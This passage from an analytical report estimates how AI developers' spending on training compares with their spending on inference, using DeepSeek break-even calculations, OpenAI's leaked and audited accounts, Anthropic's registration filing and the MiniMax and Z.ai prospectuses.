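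The 64-day break-even holds only if usage every day matches that day in February, when DeepSeek was newly famous. The calculation also leaves out the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, although it includes the cost of serving R1's users. MiniMax spent about 258,000 H800-hours on reinforcement learning for its MiniMax-M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). If R1's took as much, the break-even would rise from 64 days to 70.

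The earlier research that the $5.576 million leaves out matters far more. If DeepSeek's development compute cost four to ten times as much as the final run, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, inference would take between eight months and almost two years to cost as much.

If DeepSeek had charged R1's list prices for all of the day's tokens, it would have earned $562,027. At that rate, the surplus over serving costs would have covered the cost of the final training run in 12 days. Its actual revenue was far lower because it gave most of its services away, charged less for V3 and offered discounts at night.

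### DeepSeek's later models

Use of open-weight models had grown so much by 2026 that the rule of three now gives very short break-even times. The business outlet Yicai reported in August that OpenCode, a programming tool, handled 8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek V4 Flash in one day (吕 (2026), in *DeepSeek模型单日吞下8万亿Token，OpenAI打折追赶*). At that rate, users of this one tool would reach the model's break-even of 96 trillion tokens in 12 days.

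V4.1 Flash followed in September. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens, so inference should match pre-training after 135 trillion. In October the company said that a single cluster was serving 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). Taken at face value, that figure means inference matches pre-training every 21 hours.

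Most of those tokens were probably cached input. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* estimates that on 27 November, 98.6% of the model's tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, were input, and 98.6% of that input came from the cache. If DeepSeek's cluster has the same mix, the model actually processes only 4.3 trillion of the cluster's 155 trillion tokens a day, about half of them uncached input and half output. The break-even then moves from 21 hours to 31 days.

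Coding agents are a likely reason for such extreme caching, since an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. DeepSeek has designed for this use. *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), reports that V4.1 Flash stores about 890 bytes per token in its main cache and that DeepSeek recommends keeping cached text for at least 72 hours. OpenRouter's customers may use agents more than DeepSeek's other customers do, in which case 31 days is too long.

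The parameter count also doesn't cancel for V4.1 Flash, because the model uses about 8 billion active parameters to read input and 16 billion to write output. With the OpenRouter mix, the break-even is 21 days if each training token passes through 8 billion parameters and 42 days if it passes through 16 billion.

A cost comparison would be more reliable, but it isn't possible for this model because, as 腾讯科技 points out, DeepSeek hasn't fully disclosed its cluster's hardware or costs. DeepSeek did calculate that the cluster could earn $38 per chip-hour at off-peak prices.

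### A closed model

For a closed model, an outsider has to divide an estimated training cost by an assumed serving cost. This example assumes that a training run at Kaplan's limit of 10^26 FLOP costs $260 million, the geometric mean of the earlier range of $120 million to $560 million. It also assumes that the model sells at GPT-6-sol's prices.

A model's price can be used to estimate its serving cost. GPT-6-sol's output costs $10 per million tokens, and its average price is $2.94 per million if its mix of cached input, fresh input and output matches DeepSeek's in 2025. Inference took about 70% of OpenAI's revenue in late 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). If the same share applies to GPT-6-sol, serving it costs about $2 per million tokens, and serving 130 trillion tokens would cost as much as training it.

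| Assumption changed | Cost of the run | Serving cost per million tokens | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $260 million | $2.00 | 130 trillion |
| Cheapest run | $120 million | $2.00 | 60 trillion |
| Most expensive run | $560 million | $2.00 | 280 trillion |
| Half the FLOP went to reinforcement learning | $430 million | $2.00 | 215 trillion |
| Serving cost excludes free users | $260 million | $1.10 | 240 trillion |
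| Cached input as on OpenRouter | $260 million | $0.25 | 1,000 trillion |

The fifth row accounts for OpenAI's free users, who received 40% to 50% of its inference compute. A paid token therefore costs less to serve than the company's margin suggests. The last row has the largest effect, but it partly reflects a change in what a token means, since most of those 1,000 trillion tokens take little computation.

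The break-even point can be roughly checked from the number of training tokens, without prices. Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series implies about 27 trillion training tokens and a break-even point of 81 trillion tokens, down from the 234 trillion implied by his earlier guess.

Serving cost also depends on how fast the model writes for each user. To increase that speed, an operator serves fewer people at once on the same chips, so each user accounts for a larger share of the hardware cost. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · 每美元性能*, a page of measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of running V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200 chip at $0.20 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second per user, $2.34 at 94 and $5.69 at 138. If the closed model had these serving costs, its break-even use would drop from 1,300 trillion tokens at the slowest speed to 46 trillion at the fastest. DeepSeek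 served V3 and R1 at only 20 to 22 tokens a second, and with a faster service it would have reached break-even in fewer than 64 days.

The type of chip matters about as much. For R1 at 42 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* gives $0.11 per million tokens on the B200 and $1.36 on the older H100. A developer that trains a model on old chips and serves it on new ones must therefore serve more tokens before inference has cost as much as training.

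These costs assume $1.95 per B200-hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate of what the chip costs a large cloud company that owns it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* priced the same chip at $14.21 an hour, based on Amazon's rates for reserved blocks of time. Using one price for training and the other for serving can throw off the ratio by a factor of about seven, even if the assumptions about the model are correct.

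### The GPT-5 bundle

Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's finances to address the question. The company's revenue and costs aren't known for each model, so they grouped everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship into a "GPT-5 bundle", including GPT-4o, ChatGPT subscriptions and access for developers. The bundle covers the 127 days from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

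They estimated revenue at $6 billion by assuming steady exponential growth between OpenAI's reported monthly figures for July and December. They estimated inference cost at about $4 billion by assigning the bundle a share of the press-reported cost for the whole year, in proportion to its revenue. The first version of the study, in January 2026, had a lower inference cost. They raised it in March after receiving new information.

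That leaves about $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%, with a 90% range from 25% to 45%. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of it. The authors then compared the $2 billion with research and development spending, which they estimated at about $5 billion for the four months between OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025 and its release of GPT-5. On that basis, the bundle didn't earn back its development cost.

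The $5 billion includes salaries and data as well as compute. Over the full year, compute was a little more than half of the research and development total, so perhaps $2.8 billion of the $5 billion was compute. The final run was a much smaller part. Its cost is unknown, so the table substitutes the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, $0.39 billion. GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, but its run could have cost as much if more of it was reinforcement learning.

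| What counts as the cost of making GPT-5 | Cost | Days of inference spending | Days of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research and development, four months | $5 billion | 160 | 320 |
| Compute for research and development, four months | $2.8 billion | 90 | 180 |
| Final run only | $0.39 billion | 12 | 25 |

GPT-5 was the flagship for 127 days. If training cost includes only the final run, spending on inference passed it in less than two weeks, and the bundle earned it back within a month. Had the run cost twice as much, the bundle would have earned it back in 50 days. If training cost includes all research and development, neither happened before GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.

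The cost of the final run is the right figure for a developer that has finished its research and is deciding whether to train and release the model, because the money spent on experiments is gone either way. By that measure, GPT-5 looks like an excellent investment. But OpenAI can't keep releasing competitive models without paying for more research, so an investor should use the larger figure, which includes research. Altman and Amodei have both suggested that each model earns enough to cover its own research and development, but the study is evidence against this for GPT-5.

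The strength of that evidence depends on which research is assigned to which model. The four-month window leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that GPT-5 relied on, and it includes work that will benefit later models. The authors admit there is no clean way to divide the research. They also extended the period to include GPT-5.2. By early March 2026, gross profit had reached about $4 billion, but the additional research had raised the development cost to more than $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might make up the difference, provided OpenAI didn't have to replace the model first.

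## OpenAI's yearly spending on training and on inference

Published figures for OpenAI's 2024 inference cost range from $1.8 billion to $4 billion, and figures quoted as its training cost range from $3 billion to $7.8 billion. Depending on which two figures one compares, inference cost more than training or less than a quarter as much. Most of the figures are probably accurate for the costs they cover, but they cover different costs, and some are forecasts that people later quoted as results.

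### The estimate of July 2024

In July 2024 the technology news site The Information published *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year*, which projected that OpenAI would spend about $4 billion on inference and up to $3 billion on training that year. The site made these projections itself, using internal financial data and information from people involved in the business.

Krietzberg reports in *OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year* that, as of March, OpenAI was on pace to spend $4 billion a year renting the Microsoft servers that ran ChatGPT and its other models. OpenAI had planned to spend $800 million on training, including payments to license data. A source said it spent considerably more because it sped up its training, and The Information estimated that the training total could reach $3 billion. Staff cost another $1.5 billion.

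The inference figure came from one person who knew the cluster that OpenAI rented. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) copied the relevant passage onto his blog. The cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and about 290,000 of them ran ChatGPT. OpenAI paid a discounted $1.30 per chip-hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations*. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rent comes to

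350,000 × 8,760 × $1.30 ≈ $4.0 billion for the whole cluster, and

290,000 × 8,760 × $1.30 ≈ $3.3 billion for the chips running ChatGPT.

The $4 billion therefore looks like the rent for the entire cluster. If OpenAI used the other 60,000 chips to serve developers who pay for its models, $4 billion is a fair figure for inference, and the training-to-inference ratio is 0.75. If it used them for research, inference was closer to $3.3 billion, and the ratio is 0.9. Both ratios use the top of the range for training spending.

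### What OpenAI showed investors

Two months later, OpenAI showed investors documents that put training spending above inference spending, almost the reverse of the July estimate. According to Epoch AI's summary of press reports about the documents, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning spread over several years' accounts instead of charged all at once. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* (2024) rounds inference to $2 billion and lists $500 million for data and $700 million for salaries separately. The July estimate included data in training, so the two $3 billion figures for training don't cover the same things.

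Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on development compute, made up of $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. The research figure is twice the $1 billion charge because Epoch assumed that OpenAI spread the expense over two years. Epoch combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. Dividing the $5 billion by the $1.8 billion spent on inference gives a ratio of 2.8.

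Inference spending stays well below training spending when the two-year assumption is varied. If OpenAI spent only the $1 billion, development compute was $4 billion, or 2.2 times inference spending. If it spread the cost over three years, development compute was $6 billion, or 3.3 times inference spending. The disagreement with the July estimate must therefore come mainly from the inference figure.

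A lower price per chip can't easily explain the difference. For 290,000 chips to cost $1.8 billion over a year, OpenAI would have had to pay $0.71 per chip per hour, a little over half its already discounted rate. More likely, the documents left out some of the inference spending, or the July estimate assumed OpenAI had a large cluster all year when it had a smaller one for several months. Later leaks suggest that both happened.

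### The Azure documents

In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* (late 2025), the journalist Ed Zitron published figures from documents on OpenAI's inference spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI spent $3.77 billion in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $5.02 billion in the first half of the year. Its quarterly spending rose every quarter, from $0.55 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $3.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

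The 2024 total is more than twice what OpenAI had told investors to expect, and close to the July estimate. The July estimate was close partly by luck, because spending on Azure inference was running at only $2.2 billion a year in the first quarter of 2024 and didn't reach a pace of $4 billion a year until the third quarter.

The documents contain no training costs, so they can't give a ratio by themselves. There is also some reason to be careful with them. Zitron discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, but Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment. The documents also listed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which reportedly receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue. From these payments, Zitron calculated revenue of at least $2.5 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and he could see no path to the $13 billion that OpenAI projected for 2025.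 OpenAI's audited revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The listed payments were evidently well below 20% of revenue, perhaps because Microsoft also pays OpenAI a share of some sales and the documents show the net amount. If the payments need adjusting for this, the inference figures may need a similar adjustment.

### The audited accounts

In June 2026, Zitron (2026) published the best-supported totals, which come from OpenAI's audited accounts, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. According to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), the Financial Times verified the documents and reported the same total for 2025.

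| OpenAI's audited accounts, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| *Research and development ÷ cost of revenue* | *2.9* | *2.6* |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the services it sells. TechSpot attributes its rise to inference, which is reasonable, but the line can also include customer support, payment fees and Microsoft's share of revenue. Research and development includes salaries and data as well as compute. Auditors check that each line follows accounting rules, which have no category called "training". Treating the ratio in the last row as training divided by inference is therefore an assumption that an audit doesn't confirm.

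The accounts also list Microsoft's charges to OpenAI for services in 2025: $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion for cost of revenue and $0.53 billion for sales and marketing. These figures are more useful for the ratio because they are mostly for computing and exclude OpenAI's own salaries. Dividing the research and development charges by the sum of the other two gives 1.6, which is much lower than 2.6. However, the charges cover only one supplier, and OpenAI may have done more of its training or more of its inference elsewhere.

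### Free users

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay, and a company can reasonably treat the cost of serving them as advertising. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI does this. They cite reports that it spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, but only about $4.5 billion of that on paying users. They also noticed that The Information first reported that OpenAI spent $300 million on sales and marketing in 2024, but later described the $2 billion spent in the first half of 2025 as nearly double the 2024 total, which implies a total of over $1 billion. The simplest explanation is that the later figures include inference for free users.

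The audited accounts offer some support for this. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that inference costs quadrupled in 2025. Cost of revenue less than tripled, while sales and marketing grew fivefold. The totals also roughly fit. Inference for paying users plus Microsoft's 20% share of revenue would be $7.1 billion, close to the $7.5 billion cost of revenue.

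However, only $0.53 billion of OpenAI's sales and marketing expense came from Microsoft's charges. If OpenAI booked about $4 billion of free users' inference there, it must have bought nearly all of it from other cloud companies. That seems odd, because Microsoft was supplying most of the inference for paying users. Some of the free users' inference is therefore probably in cost of revenue.

For 2024 the possible correction is smaller. Audited sales and marketing spending was $0.8 billion higher than the $300 million reported in the press. OpenAI spent about $3.5 billion on inference if free users account for all of that difference, and at most $2.65 billion, its cost of revenue, if they account for none of it. With Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for development compute, the ratio for 2024 is between 1.4 and 1.9. Stock given to sales staff could also explain part of the difference in sales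 and marketing spending, because the press figures left out stock pay.

### Inference inside research

Even if every dollar of sales and marketing were inference, the accounts wouldn't have enough room for the spending in the Azure documents.

| $ billion | Inference at Azure | Cost of revenue | Sales and marketing | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.11 | 3.76 |
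| First half of 2025 (press-reported costs) | 5.02 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 2025, Microsoft's charges only | 8.67 by September | 6.05 | 0.53 | 6.57 |

The near-perfect match in 2024 is a coincidence, since OpenAI must have spent something on actual marketing. The last row is the most informative because it compares charges from the same supplier. By September, OpenAI's spending on Azure inference was $2.1 billion more than all of Microsoft's non-research charges for the full year. If OpenAI spent the same on Azure inference in the fourth quarter as in the third, the total for the year was $12.3 billion, or $5.7 billion more than those charges.

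One explanation is that OpenAI booked the excess as research. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data require a lot of inference. A cloud provider might well label that spending "inference", although it belongs on the training side of the ratio.

The excess could also be inference for free users that OpenAI booked as research, in which case $5.7 billion would move from the training side of the ratio to the inference side. This seems less likely, because an auditor would probably object to such a large misclassification.

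A third possibility is that the documents record inference at a higher price than OpenAI finally paid. Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier, so a discount is plausible, but it would have to be 47% to remove the whole excess. If this explanation is right, no spending needs to be moved between categories, and the accounts are a better guide than the documents to what inference cost.

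### Staff and data

Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 at $15 billion, before the audited figure of $19.18 billion was available. They attributed $8.3 billion to AI compute, $0.6 billion to other computing costs, $4.6 billion to staff (including stock), about $1 billion to data, and $0.4 billion to offices and administration.

The compute estimate is almost certainly too low, because Microsoft's charges for research and development alone were $10.59 billion. If the estimates for staff, data and offices are right, subtracting them from the audited total leaves $13.2 billion for compute, including $2.6 billion from other suppliers. If the staff estimate is also too low, compute could be close to $10.59 billion. The higher total also makes GPT-5 look less profitable, because its four months of research would have cost about $6.7 billion instead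 of $5 billion.

For inference, they used OpenAI's reported gross margin of 33% in 2025, which implies that serving all users cost about $8.8 billion. Their own figures therefore give a ratio of development compute spending to inference spending of 0.9. With the corrected range for development compute, the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.5.

### Microsoft's own use of the models

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot, and for Azure customers. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's $1.8 billion for 2024 excludes this computing. An investor in OpenAI can ignore it because Microsoft pays for the servers. Someone comparing all the computing used to run a model with the computing used to make it should include it.

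Microsoft's spending on inference for OpenAI's models isn't public. Epoch AI thinks it may have been smaller than OpenAI's own inference spending, since OpenAI's products reportedly bring in more revenue than Microsoft's versions. If Microsoft spent at most as much as OpenAI, the two companies together spent up to $3.6 billion on inference for OpenAI's models in 2024, and Epoch AI's ratio of 2.8 could fall as low as 1.4.

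### Forecasts and cash

Several of the most quoted numbers are forecasts, and OpenAI's forecasts change quickly. Its $800 million training budget for 2024 rose to $3 billion within the year. It aimed for a gross margin of 46% in 2025 but reached 33%, partly because demand exceeded expectations and it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation in July listed about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), though this figure includes infrastructure and the earlier one may not.

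A forecast can also appear to come true by accident. In 2024, both the July estimate and the investor documents predicted a loss of about $5 billion, and the audited net loss attributable to OpenAI was $5.09 billion. But that figure excluded $3.74 billion of losses attributed to other holders of stakes in the business, and OpenAI's operating loss was $8.78 billion.

Cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash outflow exceeds its inflow, is a poor guide to its spending on either training or inference. The Information reported that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, but according to the Azure documents, inference alone cost twice that. Both figures can be right, although Zitron couldn't reconcile his documents with the reported cash burn. Revenue offsets much of the spending, stock pay uses no cash, and a company can receive computing now and pay for it later. At the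 end of 2025, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion.

### The ratio under each definition

In this table, inference exceeds training if the ratio is below 1 and rivals it if the ratio is between 1 and 1.5.

| What the ratio compares | 2024 | 2025 | Evidence | Does inference rival or exceed training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs ÷ inference | 0.2–0.3 | about 0.1 | Modelled | Exceeds |
| Training and data ÷ rented servers (July 2024 estimate) | 0.75–0.9 | – | Modelled from press-reported figures | Exceeds |
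| "Training" ÷ inference in the investor documents | 1.7 | – | Press-reported forecast | No |
| Development compute ÷ inference, before the audited accounts | 2.8 | 0.9 | Modelled from press-reported figures | No in 2024, exceeds in 2025 |
| All research and development ÷ cost of revenue | 2.9 | 2.6 | Audited, seen by journalists | No |
| Microsoft's research charges ÷ its other charges | – | 1.6 | Audited, seen by journalists | No, but close |
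| Development compute ÷ inference, corrected with the audited accounts | 1.4–1.9 | 1.2–1.5 | Modelled from audited and press-reported figures | Borderline in 2024, rivals in 2025 |
| The same, if the excess at Azure served customers | 1.0–1.2 | 0.4–0.6 | Modelled from audited and leaked figures | Rivals in 2024, exceeds in 2025 |

The 2025 figure for final training runs assumes that they used the same share of development compute as in 2024, when GPT-4.5 accounted for most of their cost. The figure could easily be off by a factor of two, but inference spending would still be much larger.

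The corrected ratio of development compute to inference best matches what most people mean by the ratio of training to inference spending, because it leaves out salaries, includes free users and counts inference done for research as development. By that measure, OpenAI spent more on developing models than on running them in both years, though the difference was modest in 2025. The audited ratio of 2.6 is more reliable but less relevant, because it combines staff and data costs with compute and probably leaves out some free users. Inference spending was clearly larger in 2025 only if one compares it with final training runs alone or assumes that billions of dollars in the research accounts went to serving customers.

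### The figures for 2026

*烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) gives figures for the first quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with data for both sides of the ratio, citing The Information's report on documents that OpenAI gave shareholders. Cost of revenue, mainly inference, was $3.5 billion, and research and development was $8.6 billion. The ratio of research and development to cost of revenue was therefore 2.5, slightly below the 2.6 for 2025. The figures are press-reported, and the ratio has the same problems with staff costs and free users as the one based on audited figures.

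The press has reported only revenue and losses for the next two quarters. The second-quarter figures come from CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) and the third-quarter figures from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), both citing the Wall Street Journal. The third-quarter loss below is the reported $10.9 billion plus $2.6 billion of stock pay, to match the other quarters.

| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss | Total costs |
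|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 13.5 | 23.5 |

OpenAI spent $57.5 billion in three quarters, compared with $34 billion in all of 2025. These totals don't show how much went to research, but they limit how far the ratio of research spending to cost of revenue can have fallen. Marketing and administration cost $2.9 billion in the first quarter. If they cost the same in the third, research and cost of revenue together came to $20.6 billion. The two would be equal only if each were $10.3 billion, which is more than OpenAI earned from its services that quarter. Its gross margin was 39% in the first quarter, though it cut the prices of two new models over the summer. If that margin held, cost of revenue was about $6.1 billion in the third quarter and the ratio was between 2.1 and 2.4, depending on how much marketing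 and administration had grown.

OpenAI also expects to spend more on training than on inference in the coming years. In early 2026 it forecast spending $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. That leaves about $225 billion for inference, a training-to-inference ratio of roughly 2. For 2026 alone it planned to spend $32 billion on training.

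OpenAI forecast a cash burn of $25 billion for 2026, but it now expects to burn $45 billion after its spending sped up sharply in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The split of the increase between training and inference isn't public. A securities filing might show it, but OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

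## Yearly spending at Anthropic, MiniMax, Z.ai and the large data-centre operators

OpenAI spent 1.2 to 1.5 times as much on developing models as on running them in 2025. Anthropic's ratio that year was probably similar. At MiniMax and Z.ai, which are much smaller, development compute cost several times as much as inference. Anthropic's spending in 2026 is harder to interpret because it reports both kinds of compute in one line of its accounts. Google and Meta have published splits for their whole fleets, but these predate ChatGPT and mostly describe other kinds of model.

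### Anthropic's combined line

Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement has a single line for compute and infrastructure, which doesn't separate serving customers from developing models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying it needs compute to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models". According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, the line includes spending beyond serving customers' requests, so subtracting it from revenue doesn't give a gross margin.

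The filing has totals for the first half of the year, and an amendment of 2 November added the third quarter. These totals and the quarterly ratios in Parekh's *AI* (2026) and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) are enough to work out seven quarters of spending.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
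| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | about $1.47 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 |

The ratio for the fourth quarter of 2025 is approximate because Tully gives two slightly different values for it. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment's interim statements are unaudited.

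An investor who wants to know whether customers pay for the development of models as well as for their own use of them can compare revenue with total compute spending, without separating training from inference. Since the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue has exceeded all its spending on compute, including experiments and models it never released. In the third quarter the difference was $7.1 billion. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million because its total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Those expenses included a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations.

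### What a gross margin would imply

To estimate the training-to-inference ratio, an outsider needs a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service. If that cost consists entirely of inference, then

development compute ÷ inference = compute line ÷ (revenue × (1 − gross margin)) − 1.

Anthropic's only reported margin for a full year is 40%, for 2025. Epoch AI took it from an article in The Information, which also gave revenue of $4.5 billion and model training costs of $4.1 billion. Epoch AI treats the training costs as development compute. A 40% margin on that revenue leaves $2.7 billion for inference, so the ratio of training cost to inference cost is about 1.5. The article relied on Anthropic's projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company "somewhat speculative".

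As a partial check, the four quarters of 2025 in the filing add up to about $7.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion for the sum of the two press-reported figures. The ratio was 1.7 if the $0.6 billion difference was development compute and 1.25 if it was inference. Either way, Anthropic spent more on development than on inference in 2025, unless the 40% margin is badly wrong. The two costs would have been equal at a margin of about 20%.

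That 40% margin can't have lasted into 2026, because it would put inference costs for the first nine months at $19.9 billion, more than the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute. The next table applies higher, assumed margins to the same nine months.

| Assumed gross margin | Inference, $ billion | Development compute, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
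| 70% | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 12.2 | 1.8 |

The first row is unlikely. At a 40% margin, Anthropic spent about $1.8 billion on development compute in the last quarter of 2025. If it spent at least that much in each quarter of 2026, the nine-month total was at least $5.3 billion and the ratio was at least 0.4. Anthropic could have moved chips from research to customers when demand exceeded its supply, but lowering the ratio to 0.1 would have required moving a great many.

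There is no similar limit at the other end. The ratio would still be 1.5 if the margin had risen from 40% to 77%, a large increase but not an absurd one for a company whose revenue grew thirteenfold in a year. So the filing is compatible with inference costing more than twice as much as development, or with development costing more than inference. The two costs were equal if the margin was about 72%.

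The same two corrections apply as at OpenAI. Removing payment fees and customer support would lower the inference estimate and raise these ratios, while adding any inference for free users that was booked elsewhere would lower them. The correction for free users is probably smaller at Anthropic, because it has focused on businesses while OpenAI has the larger consumer audience. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months came from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions.

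The third quarter also shows that spending can diverge from the amount of computation. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute that quarter under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The filing's summary doesn't give the exact premium, but the table of quarters can be used to make a rough estimate. At the second quarter's rate of 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have spent $8.2 billion in the third quarter, $1.7 billion less than it did. If the short-term premium explains the whole difference, the short-term capacity cost about 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and allowing for them lowers the estimate to about 40%.

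A developer that runs short of capacity because of customer demand probably uses the extra chips to serve customers. Suppose Anthropic used all of its short-term compute this way, paid a 45% premium for it and had a gross margin of 70%. Its ratio for the third quarter would be 0.9 in dollars, but 1.4 if all the compute had cost the same. The second figure is the better measure of how chip time is split between training and inference.

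### MiniMax and Z.ai

The Hong Kong prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai report spending on development compute and inference separately. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending lists their figures alongside Anthropic's. MiniMax's amounts cover nine months of 2025 and Z.ai's cover six, so only the ratios are comparable across the columns.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
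|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| *Development compute ÷ inference* | *1.5* | *3.7* | *20* |
| *Development compute per dollar of revenue* | *$0.91* | *$2.68* | *$6.78* |
| *Inference per dollar of revenue* | *$0.60* | *$0.72* | *$0.33* |
| Evidence | Press-reported | Company-stated, in a prospectus | Company-stated, in a prospectus |

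The development figures for the Chinese companies are hard to reconcile with those Denain and Wu used. Their figure for MiniMax was $141 million over twelve months, which is less than the figure here for nine of those months. Their figure for Z.ai was $216 million over a year that includes the half-year here, which leaves only $33 million for the half before it. The two sets of figures may count different things. If the twelve-month totals are right and the companies spent evenly over the year, the ratios drop to 2.8 for MiniMax and 12 for Z.ai, both still well above Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

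Part of the difference comes from how the companies earn their money. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai made most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers. Those customers pay for the chips and electricity, so these sales add little to Z.ai's inference cost. MiniMax made most of its revenue from consumer apps, such as the companion chatbot Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, and ran the models itself. This helps explain why MiniMax spent 72 cents of each dollar of revenue on inference, while Z.ai spent 33 cents.

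Z.ai's ratio was about 13 times Anthropic's, mostly because Z.ai spent more on development per dollar of revenue. That accounts for a factor of 7.4, and its lower inference cost per dollar of revenue accounts for a factor of 1.8. If Z.ai had spent 60 cents per dollar of revenue on inference, as Anthropic did, its ratio would still have been 11. MiniMax spent a larger share of its revenue on inference than Anthropic did, but its ratio was more than twice Anthropic's.

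The main reason is that both companies were small. A developer that wants a competitive model needs a certain amount of research whether it has a thousand customers or a million, while inference grows with use. Anthropic's own history fits this. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. If its gross margin was already 40%, the ratio was then 3.2, not far from MiniMax's. By the fourth quarter it was about 1.5. (Anthropic's margin was probably lower at the start of the year, in which case the ratio fell by less.)

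The prospectuses therefore give a fair picture of two young companies in 2025, but the ratios are likely to have changed since then if sales grew faster than research. The prospectuses also leave out much of the inference that other people ran, because both companies release their model weights and anyone who serves an open model on rented chips pays for that inference themselves. If all use of Z.ai's models were counted, the ratio would be lower than 20, but outsiders can't tell how much lower.

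### Whole fleets at Google and Meta

The best-known figures for inference's share of AI computing come from Google and Meta and are several years old. David Patterson and colleagues at Google measured the energy that machine learning used in Google's data centres during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021 (*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, 2022). Inference used about three fifths each time and training used the rest, so the training-to-inference ratio was about 0.7.

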